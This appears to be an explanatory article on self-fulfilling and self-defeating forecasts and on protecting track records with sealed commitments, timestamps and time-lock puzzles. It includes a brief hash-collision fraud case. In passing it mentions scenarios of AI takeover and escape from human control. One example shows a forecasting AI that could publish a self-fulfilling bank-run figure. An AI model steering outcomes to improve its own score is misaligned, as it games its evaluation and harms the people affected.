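# Sealed, time-locked and restricted forecasts: protecting a track record from the forecast's own influence

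## How can a forecast distort its own track record?

A forecast is performative if publishing or using it changes the probability of the event it predicts. Forecasts about people are often performative, but weather forecasts are not, because people's reactions to them don't change the weather. A self-fulfilling forecast helps cause the event it predicts. For example, if a newspaper predicts a bank run, depositors may withdraw their money and so cause the run. A self-defeating forecast helps prevent the event, as may happen when a health agency predicts a severe epidemic and people respond by staying at home.

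Performativity makes it hard to judge forecasters by their results. A track record consists of a forecaster's past forecasts with their outcomes and scores, and readers use it to decide how far to trust the next forecast. If a forecast affects the outcome, the score no longer measures judgement alone. Contamination is the resulting change in the score, which can raise a poor forecaster's score or lower a good one's. One remedy is to hide the forecast until resolution, when the outcome is certain and anyone can work out the score.

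### Examples from AI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how a forecast of AI progress can fulfil itself. Optimistic forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) attract money and skilled staff, which may speed up development. The review cites Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as a precedent. Chip makers turned it into a shared plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since any company that didn't keep pace would fall behind. A forecaster who predicted the continued doubling would have built a good track record, partly because the industry was working to the same schedule.

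A warning can instead help prevent the event it predicts. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, predicted very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, and called for a pause in development. The blogger thezvi reported the prediction in *Quickly, There's No Time* and noted that such timelines lengthen if laboratories or governments act together to slow frontier development. If the warning helped bring about a pause and no takeover followed, a simple score table would list the prediction as failed, even though Christiano might have been right about what would have happened without the pause. A conditional forecast reduces this problem by giving a separate probability of the event for each possible response.

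A forecaster's intentions do not determine whether a forecast affects the outcome, or in which direction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and several co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems automate AI research and escape human control. In a footnote quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, they deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the scenario will not happen. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report of a Guardian story, US vice-president JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview the month after it came out. That is weak evidence that it influenced policy, but it shows that a forecast can reach someone with the power to change the outcome.

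The clearest recent case is an essay that the investment research firm Citrini published in February 2026. Written as if in June 2028, it described a world in which AI had destroyed so many office jobs that US unemployment passed 10% and the S&P 500 share index fell by 38%. It was labelled "scenario, not a prediction". According to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*, the S&P 500 lost 1% on the next trading day, and shares in several companies named in the essay fell sharply. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

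The fall had other possible causes. On the same day, Anthropic announced a tool for COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still depend on, and IBM's shares fell 13.2%. Investors were also worried about new US tariffs. Nobody can observe that Monday without the essay, so any estimate of its share of the fall is a guess. In the longer term, the essay could even make its scenario less likely. PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk* quotes the co-author Alap Shah as saying that the aim was to prevent anything like the scenario from happening.

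### Can a public forecast be correct at all?

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts undermine themselves (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). He argued that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He illustrated the regress with Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to travel to Dover, Moriarty will wait there, so Holmes should get off earlier, but Moriarty can foresee that too, and so on.

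In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which may. They asked whether a forecaster could allow for a public prediction's own effect and still be right. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election polls. Polls may draw voters towards the leading party (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong either effect is.

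The answer was yes, on the main condition that the result changes smoothly, with no jumps, as the published forecast rises. Suppose that a candidate would win 40% of the vote if a pollster published a forecast of 0%, and 70% if the pollster published 100%. The result is above the forecast in the first case and below it in the second, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. If the response follows a straight line, they are equal at about 57%, which means that if the pollster publishes that figure, the candidate wins that share after voters react. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) generalizes this by defining a forecast as correct if it matches the probabilities that hold once the forecaster has issued it, and self-defeating if it does not.

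Even if a fixed point exists, it may be of little use. Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would have to know exactly how people respond, including how far they believe the forecast, and might never learn this. A fixed point may also not exist. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction rests on a very narrow class of data.

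*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can learn from observed outcomes to issue calibrated public forecasts, even when the forecasts influence those outcomes. Calibrated means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. The algorithm doesn't need to know in advance how people respond to forecasts, and it works even if a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in their response. But the paper also proves that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in what happens. For example, if publishing a probability always made it the true one, a forecaster who published 50% for every event would be perfectly calibrated but would give readers no way to tell which events would happen.

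There may also be several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, where readers' responses would make 10%, 60% or 90% correct once published. An AI that published 90% would be as honest as one that published 10%, and its record would look just as good, but the bank would probably fail. The 1954 result shows that a forecast can agree with an outcome it helped to produce, but this does not protect the track record, because a score cannot distinguish that agreement from foresight.

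### What happens to the score

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. If an event has probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

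The term (q − p)² is the forecaster's error, and p(1 − p) is the uncertainty of the event, which no forecaster can avoid.

To add the influence of the forecast, Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses a linear drift model, in which publication pulls the event's probability part of the way towards the forecast:

realised probability = a × forecast + (1 − a) × original probability.

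The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the forecast influences the event. At a = 0 the forecast has no effect, and at a = 1 the event's probability becomes the probability the forecaster published.

Suppose an event has an original probability of 30%, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 30%. If neither publishes, the first has an expected Brier score of 0.30 (0.09 for error and 0.21 for uncertainty) and the second has 0.21, so the better forecaster is ahead. If the 60% forecast is published, the 30% forecast stays private, and a = 0.5, the event's probability rises to 45%. Both forecasts are then 15 percentage points away from it, so both forecasters have an expected score of 0.27.

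| Influence of the published 60% forecast | Event's probability | Expected score of the 60% forecaster | Expected score of the 30% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0) | 30% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| a = 0.25 | 37.5% | 0.285 | 0.24 |
| a = 0.5 | 45% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| a = 0.75 | 52.5% | 0.255 | 0.30 |

At a = 0.5, the worse forecaster gains 0.03, while the better one, who judged the original situation exactly right and influenced nothing, loses 0.06. Publication shrinks the worse forecaster's error to (1 − a) times the original gap between the two forecasts and gives the better forecaster an error of a times that gap. The worse forecaster therefore scores better whenever a is above one half, whatever the size of the gap.

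The model also gives forecasters a reason to misreport. Suppose a forecaster knows that the original probability is 30% and that a = 0.5. Publishing 30% leaves the probability unchanged and gives an expected Brier score of 0.21. Publishing 0% lowers the probability to 15% and improves the expected score to 0.15. When influence is weaker, the incentive is slight, and at a = 0.1 the best figure to publish is 27.5%. Strictly proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, give honest forecasts the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. Chan proved that under drift, no such rule makes honesty the best policy unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. Penalties for failing an audit bring the best report closer to the truth but never all the way. As an alternative, Chan proposes paying a fixed fee and punishing misreporting, though it is unclear how one would punish an algorithm.

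A forecaster can score well by finding out how the world is or by pushing it towards something easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering.

In the drift model, an accurate forecast leaves the event unchanged, so the model cannot describe a sound warning that people heed. Chan's other model, reversion, comes closer. The nearer a published forecast is to 0% or 100%, the more it pushes the event's probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner do not bother to vote. In that model, a correct forecast of 90% lowers the event's probability to about 64%, and the forecaster's expected score worsens from 0.09 to about 0.29. A rival who had privately forecast 60%, far from the original probability, would now expect a better score of about 0.23. These figures depend on Chan's choice of formula, and a real warning may have a much larger effect or none.

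A forecaster's record can improve even when the forecaster does not. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choices by a fixed policy. The accuracy of the predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants adapted their behaviour to them. Accuracy rose when the AI kept predicting two boxes but barely changed when it kept predicting one. Participants' own estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 57.6% throughout, so the better record did not increase their trust in it, but someone who looked only at the hit rate could well have concluded that the AI had some skill.

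*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes how this can happen with hospital models that predict death. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient because a model predicts they will die, the patient may die as a result, and the model's measured accuracy goes up. The paper's example of the opposite error is a pandemic forecast that leads to effective restrictions. The public may then conclude that the forecast was wrong and trust the next one less.

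A forecaster's influence will probably change over their career. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) expects AI forecasts to influence society more as their accuracy approaches that of the best human forecasters. If so, the track records people most want to rely on will be the most contaminated.

### Reasons for hiding a forecast

People hide forecasts for three reasons. The first is to keep a forecast from influencing its own track record. This requires secrecy only until the forecast resolves. The forecaster then has to publish everything, including the failures, or there is no record to inspect.

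Another reason to withhold a forecast is to prevent harm from the information itself. A researcher who expects AGI soon because of a particular technical method may keep quiet to avoid pointing others towards it. That danger does not end when the question resolves, so the forecast may have to stay hidden permanently.

The remaining reason is commercial or state secrecy. PYMNTS reports that James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, told Bloomberg the essay would not have been free if its effect on share prices had been foreseeable. Charging for a forecast preserves its value to the buyers, but their trades can still change the outcome, just as open publication can. Intelligence agencies keep their forecasts from rivals but give them to the officials best placed to change the outcome.

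There are three main ways to keep a forecast's influence out of its track record. A sealed forecast is fixed in advance and, until the question resolves, shown to nobody who could act on it. A time-lock is encryption designed to prevent anyone, in some versions even the forecaster, from reading the text before a certain time. A restricted forecast goes before resolution to a named, limited audience, such as a minister's staff or a company's board, so it can affect the outcome only through them.

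## What does a cryptographic commitment to a forecast prove?

Anyone who keeps a forecast secret until the event must later convince readers that it has not changed. *Securing a prediction about a future event*, a question on a computer security forum, gives an example. Alice predicts that Bob will spill his milk at 9:17 on 24 April. If she tells him beforehand, he may avoid milk that morning, but if she waits until afterwards, he can accuse her of making it up. To make a cryptographic commitment, Alice calculates a short code from her text and publishes the code before the event. She publishes the text afterwards, and Bob can check that it matches the code.

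The code is a hash, the output of a public procedure that turns any text into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Any change to the text, even an extra space, gives a completely different hash.

### The procedure

Suppose an economist wants to forecast whether US unemployment will pass 10% by June 2028, as in Citrini's scenario, without alarming investors.

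1. The economist writes a plain text file with the question, the probability (say 4%) and the resolution rule, for example that the first figure published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics decides the matter.
2. A computer generates a nonce, a long random number for use only once, and the economist adds it to the file.
3. The economist computes the SHA-256 hash of the whole file.
4. The economist publishes the hash somewhere that gives it an independent date, and keeps the file private.
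5. After resolution, the economist publishes the file, including the nonce.
6. Anyone who wishes can recompute the hash, compare it with the published one and score the forecast.

The resolution rule has to be in the file, or the author could choose a convenient reading of the question once the answer is known. The author's name should be there too, because otherwise somebody else could copy the hash and later claim the forecast. George, in *Sealed Predictions*, describes a website that automates these steps and uses the formula

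hash = SHA-256("sealed:" + nonce + ":" + forecast).

The Financial Bubble Experiment applied the same idea to forecasts of market bubbles.

### Hiding and binding

A commitment must be hiding, meaning nobody can work out the forecast from the published hash, and binding, meaning the author cannot produce a different forecast with the same hash.

Without a nonce, the commitment would not hide the forecast. A whole-number probability from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values, so a reader who knows or guesses the wording of the file can hash all 101 versions in a fraction of a second to see which one matches. Allowing one decimal place raises the number to only 1,001. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards agency, lists preimage resistance among the properties of an approved hash function, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a randomly chosen hash. Preimage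 resistance doesn't protect a forecast with so few possible values, because a reader can try them all.

A nonce of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a reader would have to try each one with each of the 101 probabilities. At a billion billion hashes per second, this would take about a million billion years. Each forecast needs its own nonce, because revealing a forecast also reveals its nonce. If a second forecast used the same nonce, readers could then find it by trying the 101 probabilities.

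Binding depends on collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same hash. Making it infeasible to match a given text is not enough, because a dishonest author can choose both texts before publishing anything. By brute force, matching a given text under a 256-bit hash takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, while finding any matching pair takes about 2¹²⁸. Both are far beyond any computer, but the gap explains why binding tends to be the first property of a hash function to fail.

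Alice could also encrypt her prediction and give Bob the password afterwards, but this wouldn't always prove what she had predicted. Ciphers are designed to keep texts secret, and with some of them the author can later supply a different password that decrypts the same file to a different message. George's website therefore encrypts forecasts to store them and separately publishes a hash so that readers can detect any later change.

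### Dating the commitment

A hash on a forecaster's own website is poor evidence of when the forecast was made, since the forecaster could have posted it after the event and backdated it. Anthropic (2026), for example, keeps a public ledger of commitments to reports of software flaws found by its AI models. It states that the dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed a hash. Such dates may be enough for tracking repairs, but a forecaster's critics would want a date from someone else.

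In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Haber and Stornetta proposed a way to date digital documents. They wanted an equivalent of the bound laboratory notebook, whose numbered pages make it hard to insert an entry later. A client sends a time-stamping service only the document's hash, so the service never sees the document. The service adds the date, signs the result and returns it as a certificate.

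A dishonest service could still sign a false date. To prevent this, each certificate also contains data from the one before it. The service can't insert a backdated entry, because other clients already hold the certificates that should have followed it, and those contain no data from it. The service could then cheat only by faking a chain of certificates so long that anyone checking it gives up. Another scheme uses the hash to determine which other users must sign as witnesses. If a tenth of users would lie and the scheme requires 20 witnesses, a cheat would need about 10²⁰ attempts to find a hash that selected only liars.

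Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later described a collusion attack on Haber and Stornetta's scheme, so it is safer to publish the hash as widely as possible as well. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed a way to do this for many hashes at once. The service combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one is left, which it prints in a newspaper. Library copies then make the record very hard to alter. Even if a million people take part, each needs to keep only 20 other hashes to prove that theirs was included.

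A timestamp proves that a text existed by a certain date, but the author may have written it years earlier. This hardly matters for a single forecast, since readers mainly want to know that it came before the outcome. It matters more when they compare two forecasters, because the one who wrote later may have had more information. As Bayer and colleagues explain, an author can prove that a text was written after a given moment only by including something that nobody could have predicted before then. A forecaster could include the previous day's closing share prices.

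### The 2007 election forecast

On 30 November 2007, the cryptographers Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict who would win. They said they would keep the name secret so as not to influence voters. They published a hash of the document containing their prediction, computed with the older function MD5, and promised to release the document after the election.

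Further down the same page, they explained that they had prepared 12 PDF files, each naming a different winner, and that all 12 had the same MD5 hash. They showed ten of them, including files for Barack Obama, John McCain, Al Gore, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey, and kept two hidden as a challenge to readers. After Obama won the election, they could have released only the file naming him.

The idea came from Kelsey and Kohno (2005), in *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack*. In their story, Nostradamus publishes an MD5 hash in a newspaper advertisement and claims to have predicted share prices for the end of the year. A year later he publishes a text that contains the correct prices and matches the hash. The attack lets him write the prediction after the event and add an ending calculated to give the text the promised hash. Kelsey and Kohno estimated that this would take about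 2⁸⁷ steps for a 128-bit hash such as MD5, which was too many to be practical. The 2007 team needed far less computing because they wrote all their predictions in advance.

MD5 reads a file in blocks and updates an internal state after each one. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed how to find two different files with the same MD5 hash, but their method required the files to be identical apart from a few random-looking characters. Stevens and colleagues improved the method so that the files could begin with any content. They added calculated data to both files until they reached the same internal state. If the files were identical from there on, their hashes matched.

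The team did this 11 times to join 12 files, because each join combined two files or groups of files into one group. They had started with eight files and added four more after the announcement of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, which Gore shared. Each join took less than two days on one PlayStation and one PC. They hid the calculated data in an invisible image inside each PDF. Anyone who examined one of the files, even bit by bit, would have found one candidate's name and no sign of the other 11.

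The team had chosen MD5 to persuade people to stop using it. In *PlayStation 3 used to predict next US president* (2007), a news item from his institute, CWI, Stevens urged them to move to safer functions such as SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256. The demonstration also shows that a good reason for secrecy is not evidence of honesty. Protecting voters from influence is a legitimate reason to hide an election forecast, but here it also helped conceal the deception, because nobody could ask to see the document before the election.

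### Which hash functions are safe today

SHA-1, the usual replacement for MD5, has failed in the same way. Cimpanu's *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger* reports that researchers produced the first real collision in 2017, and that in 2019 others extended the attack to files whose different beginnings the attacker chooses, as the 2007 trick requires. NIST tells US federal agencies not to use SHA-1 for new timestamps and plans to retire it completely by the end of 2030. It recommends SHA-256 as a minimum where systems must work together, and sees no need to move from SHA-2 to the newer SHA-3.

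SHA-256 processes each block in 64 steps, and researchers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of steps for which collisions are practical from 31 to 35. A follow-up, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (2026), described a feasible attack on 36 steps and another on 38 steps that would take about 2¹⁰⁴ operations, too many for anyone to carry out. The full function remains safe, though the attacks improved noticeably within a year.

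Attacks on cryptography may improve faster with AI. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. HAWK and AES are not hash functions, and neither result affected systems in use. But a commitment to a forecast about 2040 must stay secure until then.

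A forecaster can renew a commitment before the old hash function fails. Haber and Stornetta suggested time-stamping the old certificate again with a newer method, but Bayer and colleagues found that this isn't enough if the old function's weakness allows collisions, because a dishonest forecaster may already have two texts that fit the certificate. The new time-stamp must cover the text too. The forecaster can do this without revealing the forecast by using the newer function to hash the forecast, the nonce and the old certificate together, and publishing only the result.

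Using a plain-text file also offers some protection. The 2007 team had to hide meaningless data in its files, and a PDF has plenty of room for it. A few lines of plain text have very little, provided that the rules also fix the length of the nonce. Otherwise, a forecaster could easily hide the data in a long nonce, since readers expect a nonce to look random.

### Selective revealing

Even with a perfect hash function, a commitment does not show how many other forecasts the author has hidden. Ten yes/no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers. A person can write a file for each pattern, commit to all of them in a few seconds and, once the answers are known, reveal only the one with every answer correct. The revealed forecast has a valid hash, a genuine timestamp and a perfect Brier score of 0, even though producing it took no forecasting skill.

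Even without a file for every possible pattern, a forecaster who commits to several has a better chance of having a perfect one to reveal. A single pattern chosen at random has about a 0.1% chance of being perfect, but with 100 different patterns, the chance that one is perfect is about 10%. A reader who sees only the revealed file cannot tell whether the forecaster committed to one pattern or 100.

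A forecaster who makes only one forecast per question can get a similar benefit by not revealing the bad ones. In January 2011, Quirinus_Quirrell (2011), in *A Sealed Prediction*, posted a SHA-1 hash on the forum LessWrong and promised to write about the prediction later. Other users copied the hash into their comments in case the author edited it. This did not ensure that the author would reveal the text, which had still not appeared nearly eight years later. One commenter, who had seen many hashed predictions but never a revealed one, said that a successful one would now be about as impressive as a winning lottery ticket.

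The remedy is a single numbered public list where each forecaster registers every commitment with a deadline for revealing it, and where nobody can delete an entry. George's website forbids deletion for this reason. Anthropic's ledger keeps withdrawn commitments and marks them as withdrawn. Publishing the questions and hiding only the probabilities is better still, with each person limited to one commitment per question so that nobody can enter both answers.

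The list also needs a rule for forecasts that the author never reveals. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to every event, but only half happen. Each hit scores 0.04 and each miss 0.64, so the full record averages 0.34, worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by always saying 50%. The next table shows what the forecaster would score by hiding the misses.

| How the list treats an unrevealed forecast | Score after hiding every miss |
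|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 0.04 |
| Scores it as if the forecaster had said 50% | 0.145 |
| Scores it as a complete failure (1) | 0.52 |

Only the last rule removes the reward for withholding a forecast, because no forecast can score worse than 1. It also penalizes honest forecasters who lose a file or a nonce, or who find that publishing their reasoning would be dangerous. A trusted third party could keep a copy to guard against loss, but it is hard to exempt dangerous texts without letting everyone else claim the same exemption.

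These rules work only if the list ties each forecaster to one identity. Otherwise, someone with 1,024 accounts could follow the rules on every account, entering a different pattern under each and revealing them all on time, then abandon all but the one with a perfect record. Checking names or charging a deposit makes this harder. The one-identity requirement is easier to enforce for known institutions than for anonymous users.

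A perfect record can also occur without cheating. If 1,024 people guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will get all ten right. Readers therefore need to know how many people took part before they credit the winner with skill. They also need to know who chose the questions, since a forecaster who registers only easy ones can reveal every forecast and still look highly skilled.

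### Why a commitment does not guarantee secrecy

A hash conceals the text from people who have only the hash, but the author can show the text to anyone at any time. The commitment makes such a leak more convincing. In a blog post on the prediction market Augur, Ethereum (2015) pointed out that users who have committed to an answer can reveal it early to chosen people, who can check it against the published hash. An economist could likewise show a bank the sealed unemployment forecast and its nonce, and the bank could verify that this was the forecast on record before trading on it. The file would still match the hash after resolution, so the match would not show whether anyone had seen the forecast early.

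The author also knows the forecast and may act on it, for example by selling shares before a predicted crash. The commitment itself can influence people too. If a well-known epidemiologist posts an unexplained hash at the start of an outbreak, followers may guess that the news is bad and change their plans. They have more to go on if the list of questions is public.

A commitment therefore stops the author from changing the forecast, but the forecast can still distort the track record by influencing events, which only secrecy can prevent.

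## How can a forecast be kept shut until a set date?

A forecaster who uses only a cryptographic commitment can still reveal the text early or never reveal it. To give up some of that control, the forecaster can leave the text with an outside operator (escrow), lock it behind a long calculation (a time-lock puzzle), or encrypt it and rely on a network of organizations to release the decryption key at a set time (threshold time-lock encryption). The forecaster can still tell people the forecast under all three methods, so the table lists only the other ways it could become known early.

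| What keeps the forecast shut | Who could open it early | Who could stop it from opening |
|---|---|---|
| The author's silence | Nobody but the author, if the commitment is sound | The author |
| Escrow with one operator | The operator, or someone who breaks into the server | The operator |
| Time-lock puzzle | Anyone with unexpectedly fast hardware, or anyone who can factor a large number | Nobody, but it stays shut until somebody does the computing |
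| Threshold time-lock encryption | A majority of the network's computers, acting together | Nearly half of them, by going offline |

A carelessly made commitment can fail even if its author never reveals the contents. On 30 November 2026, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted a hash of an unpublished paper's title without adding a random nonce to prevent guessing. According to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026), Michael Debono posted a 16-word title with the same hash less than an hour later and thanked the AI model Gemini. It is unclear whether Debono guessed the title or had seen the paper.

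### Escrow

George, whose hashing formula appeared earlier, runs Sealed, a small web app that holds forecasts in escrow. The user writes a public premise, a hidden claim and a reveal date. The server sends the claim to an OpenAI moderation service to screen out offensive content, then encrypts it with AES-256-GCM, a standard method that also detects tampering. It encrypts that encryption key with a master key stored at Amazon. On the reveal date, the server decrypts the claim, checks it against the published hash and posts the text and the nonce. The user can reread the claim but cannot edit or delete it, so a forecaster cannot hide a failure by staying silent.

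The operator could read the claims early, as George admits. Anyone with access to the database and the server's settings could decrypt them, and at present only George has that access. Early decryption would leave traces in the logs, but that helps users only if somebody other than George inspects the logs. George could have let users hold their own keys, but then the automatic reveal would have depended on the users.

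The service may also close before the reveal date. Donations help pay for the servers, and George, who writes under a pseudonym, promises to honour existing claims even if the app does not become popular. Trusting a pseudonymous operator may be good enough for a bet between friends, but if a forecast could move share prices, the operator would have a strong reason to read it early.

Splitting the key among several agents avoids having to trust a single operator. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes a scheme in which a chosen number of agents, the threshold, can rebuild the key. With five agents and a threshold of three, three agents would need to be dishonest to open the forecast early, and three would need to be missing to keep it shut. Raising the threshold to four makes early opening harder, but the loss of any two agents then blocks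 the release.

### Time-lock puzzles

Rivest and colleagues also looked for a lock that needs no trusted agent. Opening it must require a calculation in which each step depends on the result of the step before, so that extra computers are of little use. Encrypting the forecast with a fairly short key, throwing the key away and letting readers search for it works badly, because a thousand computers can search a thousand times as fast as one, and a lucky searcher may find the key almost at once.

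Rivest and colleagues chose repeated squaring. In what follows, "mod n" means the remainder after division by n.

1. The author picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get n = pq.
2. If a solver's computer can do S squarings per second and the lock should last T seconds, the author sets the number of squarings at t = T × S.
3. The author encrypts the forecast with a random key K.
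4. The author picks a starting number a, calculates b = a^(2^t) mod n and hides the key by adding b to it: C = K + b (mod n).
5. The author publishes n, a, t, C and the encrypted forecast, and erases p, q and K.

A reader finds b by starting with a and squaring it repeatedly, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. Subtracting b from C then gives the key. Making a ten-year puzzle this way would take the author ten years, so the author uses the factors of n, p and q, to find b faster. The author calculates φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1), reduces the exponent 2^t to e = 2^t mod φ(n), and then finds b = a^e mod n. This takes a fraction of a second even when t is in the trillions.

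For a toy example, let p = 7 and q = 11, so n = 77. The author wants to hide the number 30 behind ten squarings, starting from 2. A reader has to go through every step:

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

The author knows that φ(n) = 6 × 10 = 60. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the answer is 2⁴ = 16. The author publishes 30 + 16 = 46, and the reader subtracts 16 to recover 30. When n is this small, the results soon start to repeat, which gives the reader another shortcut. If n has hundreds of digits, the results are extremely unlikely to repeat within any practical number of steps.

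When a time-lock puzzle opens depends on when someone starts solving it. Rivest and colleagues point out that a ten-year puzzle needs a computer working on it for ten years, so if nobody starts until year five, the answer will arrive in about year fifteen. They thought the method best suited to locks of less than a month, and preferred trusted agents where the exact time matters.

### The puzzle meant to last 35 years

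In 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary by filling a time capsule, to be opened when someone solved a puzzle set by Rivest. The puzzle, LCS35, required about 80 trillion squarings, which Rivest expected to take 35 years. Rivest explained in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that a computer in 1999 could do about 3,000 squarings per second and would have needed more than 800 years at that speed. He assumed that computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that, making them about 65 times faster in all.

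Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, found the answer on 15 April 2019. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) reports that the calculation took three years and three months. Fabrot used an ordinary PC processor, which must have averaged about 780,000 squarings per second, 260 times the 1999 speed. A second team, led by Simon Peffers, finished on 10 May after two months, at about 15 million squarings per second. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* explains that this team ran a new squaring algorithm on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire for a particular task.

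Both solvers carried out all 80 trillion steps, but each step took much less time than Rivest had predicted. The puzzle stayed shut for 20 years partly because Fabrot did not start until about 2016, and by 2019 a well-equipped team could open it in only two months. Rivest had not known that anyone was working on it. Fabrot announced the answer, but a trader who opened a locked market forecast the same way would have good reason to keep quiet.

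Rivest then set a harder puzzle. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) estimates that it will last at least 15 years. The puzzle requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35. The 2019 chip would need about 150 years to do them, even if the larger n did not slow it down, so the new estimate also depends on a guess about future hardware. This time, the laboratory's director will open the new time capsule in 2034 if nobody has solved the puzzle by then, according to ScienceBlogs' *ron rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019).

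### Opening a puzzle by factoring

Anyone who can factor n into p and q can use the author's shortcut, however many squarings the puzzle requires. The organizers of a 2019 hacking contest set a copy of LCS35 with a different n, and sectt's *Time Capsule* describes how a team factored that n and skipped the squarings. Money also helps much more with factoring than with squaring, because thousands of computers can share the work of factoring.

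RSA encryption relies on the same difficulty, so records for factoring RSA numbers show how large n needs to be. The record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the work at the equivalent of about 4,900 days on a single graphics processor, at a cost of $414,000. AI agents helped adapt existing software to graphics processors, and the main calculation took about two weeks on many processors at once. Later that month, Steve Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with help from the AI model Claude and up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips, as Freedom Bunker reports.

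A time-lock puzzle with an n of 896 bits or fewer is therefore no longer safe from a well-funded reader, even if it requires a century of squaring. A 1,024-bit puzzle has little safety margin left. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a method that Google DeepMind's AI agents found for attacking many numbers of the same length together. The method cuts the average computation needed for each additional 1,024-bit number about 30-fold compared with earlier techniques. A website that locked each forecast behind its own 1,024-bit number would be a natural target.

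Despite the September records, 2,048-bit puzzles are still too hard to break by factoring. Lu and Weis both used the existing factoring method, and the work it requires rises steeply with the length of the number. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, rates an 862-bit number at about 74 bits of security, meaning that breaking it takes about as much work as searching for a 74-bit key. The usual formula gives about 110 bits for a 2,048-bit number, which is 36 bits more and so means about 70 billion times as much work.

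A new mathematical method could change this suddenly. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency began a review. No laboratory had claimed such a result by the end of the month. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) notes that even a factoring algorithm that is fast in theory might be too slow in practice. But the author of a puzzle meant to last until 2040 is assuming that nobody will find a practical algorithm in the next 14 years.

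### Threshold time-lock encryption

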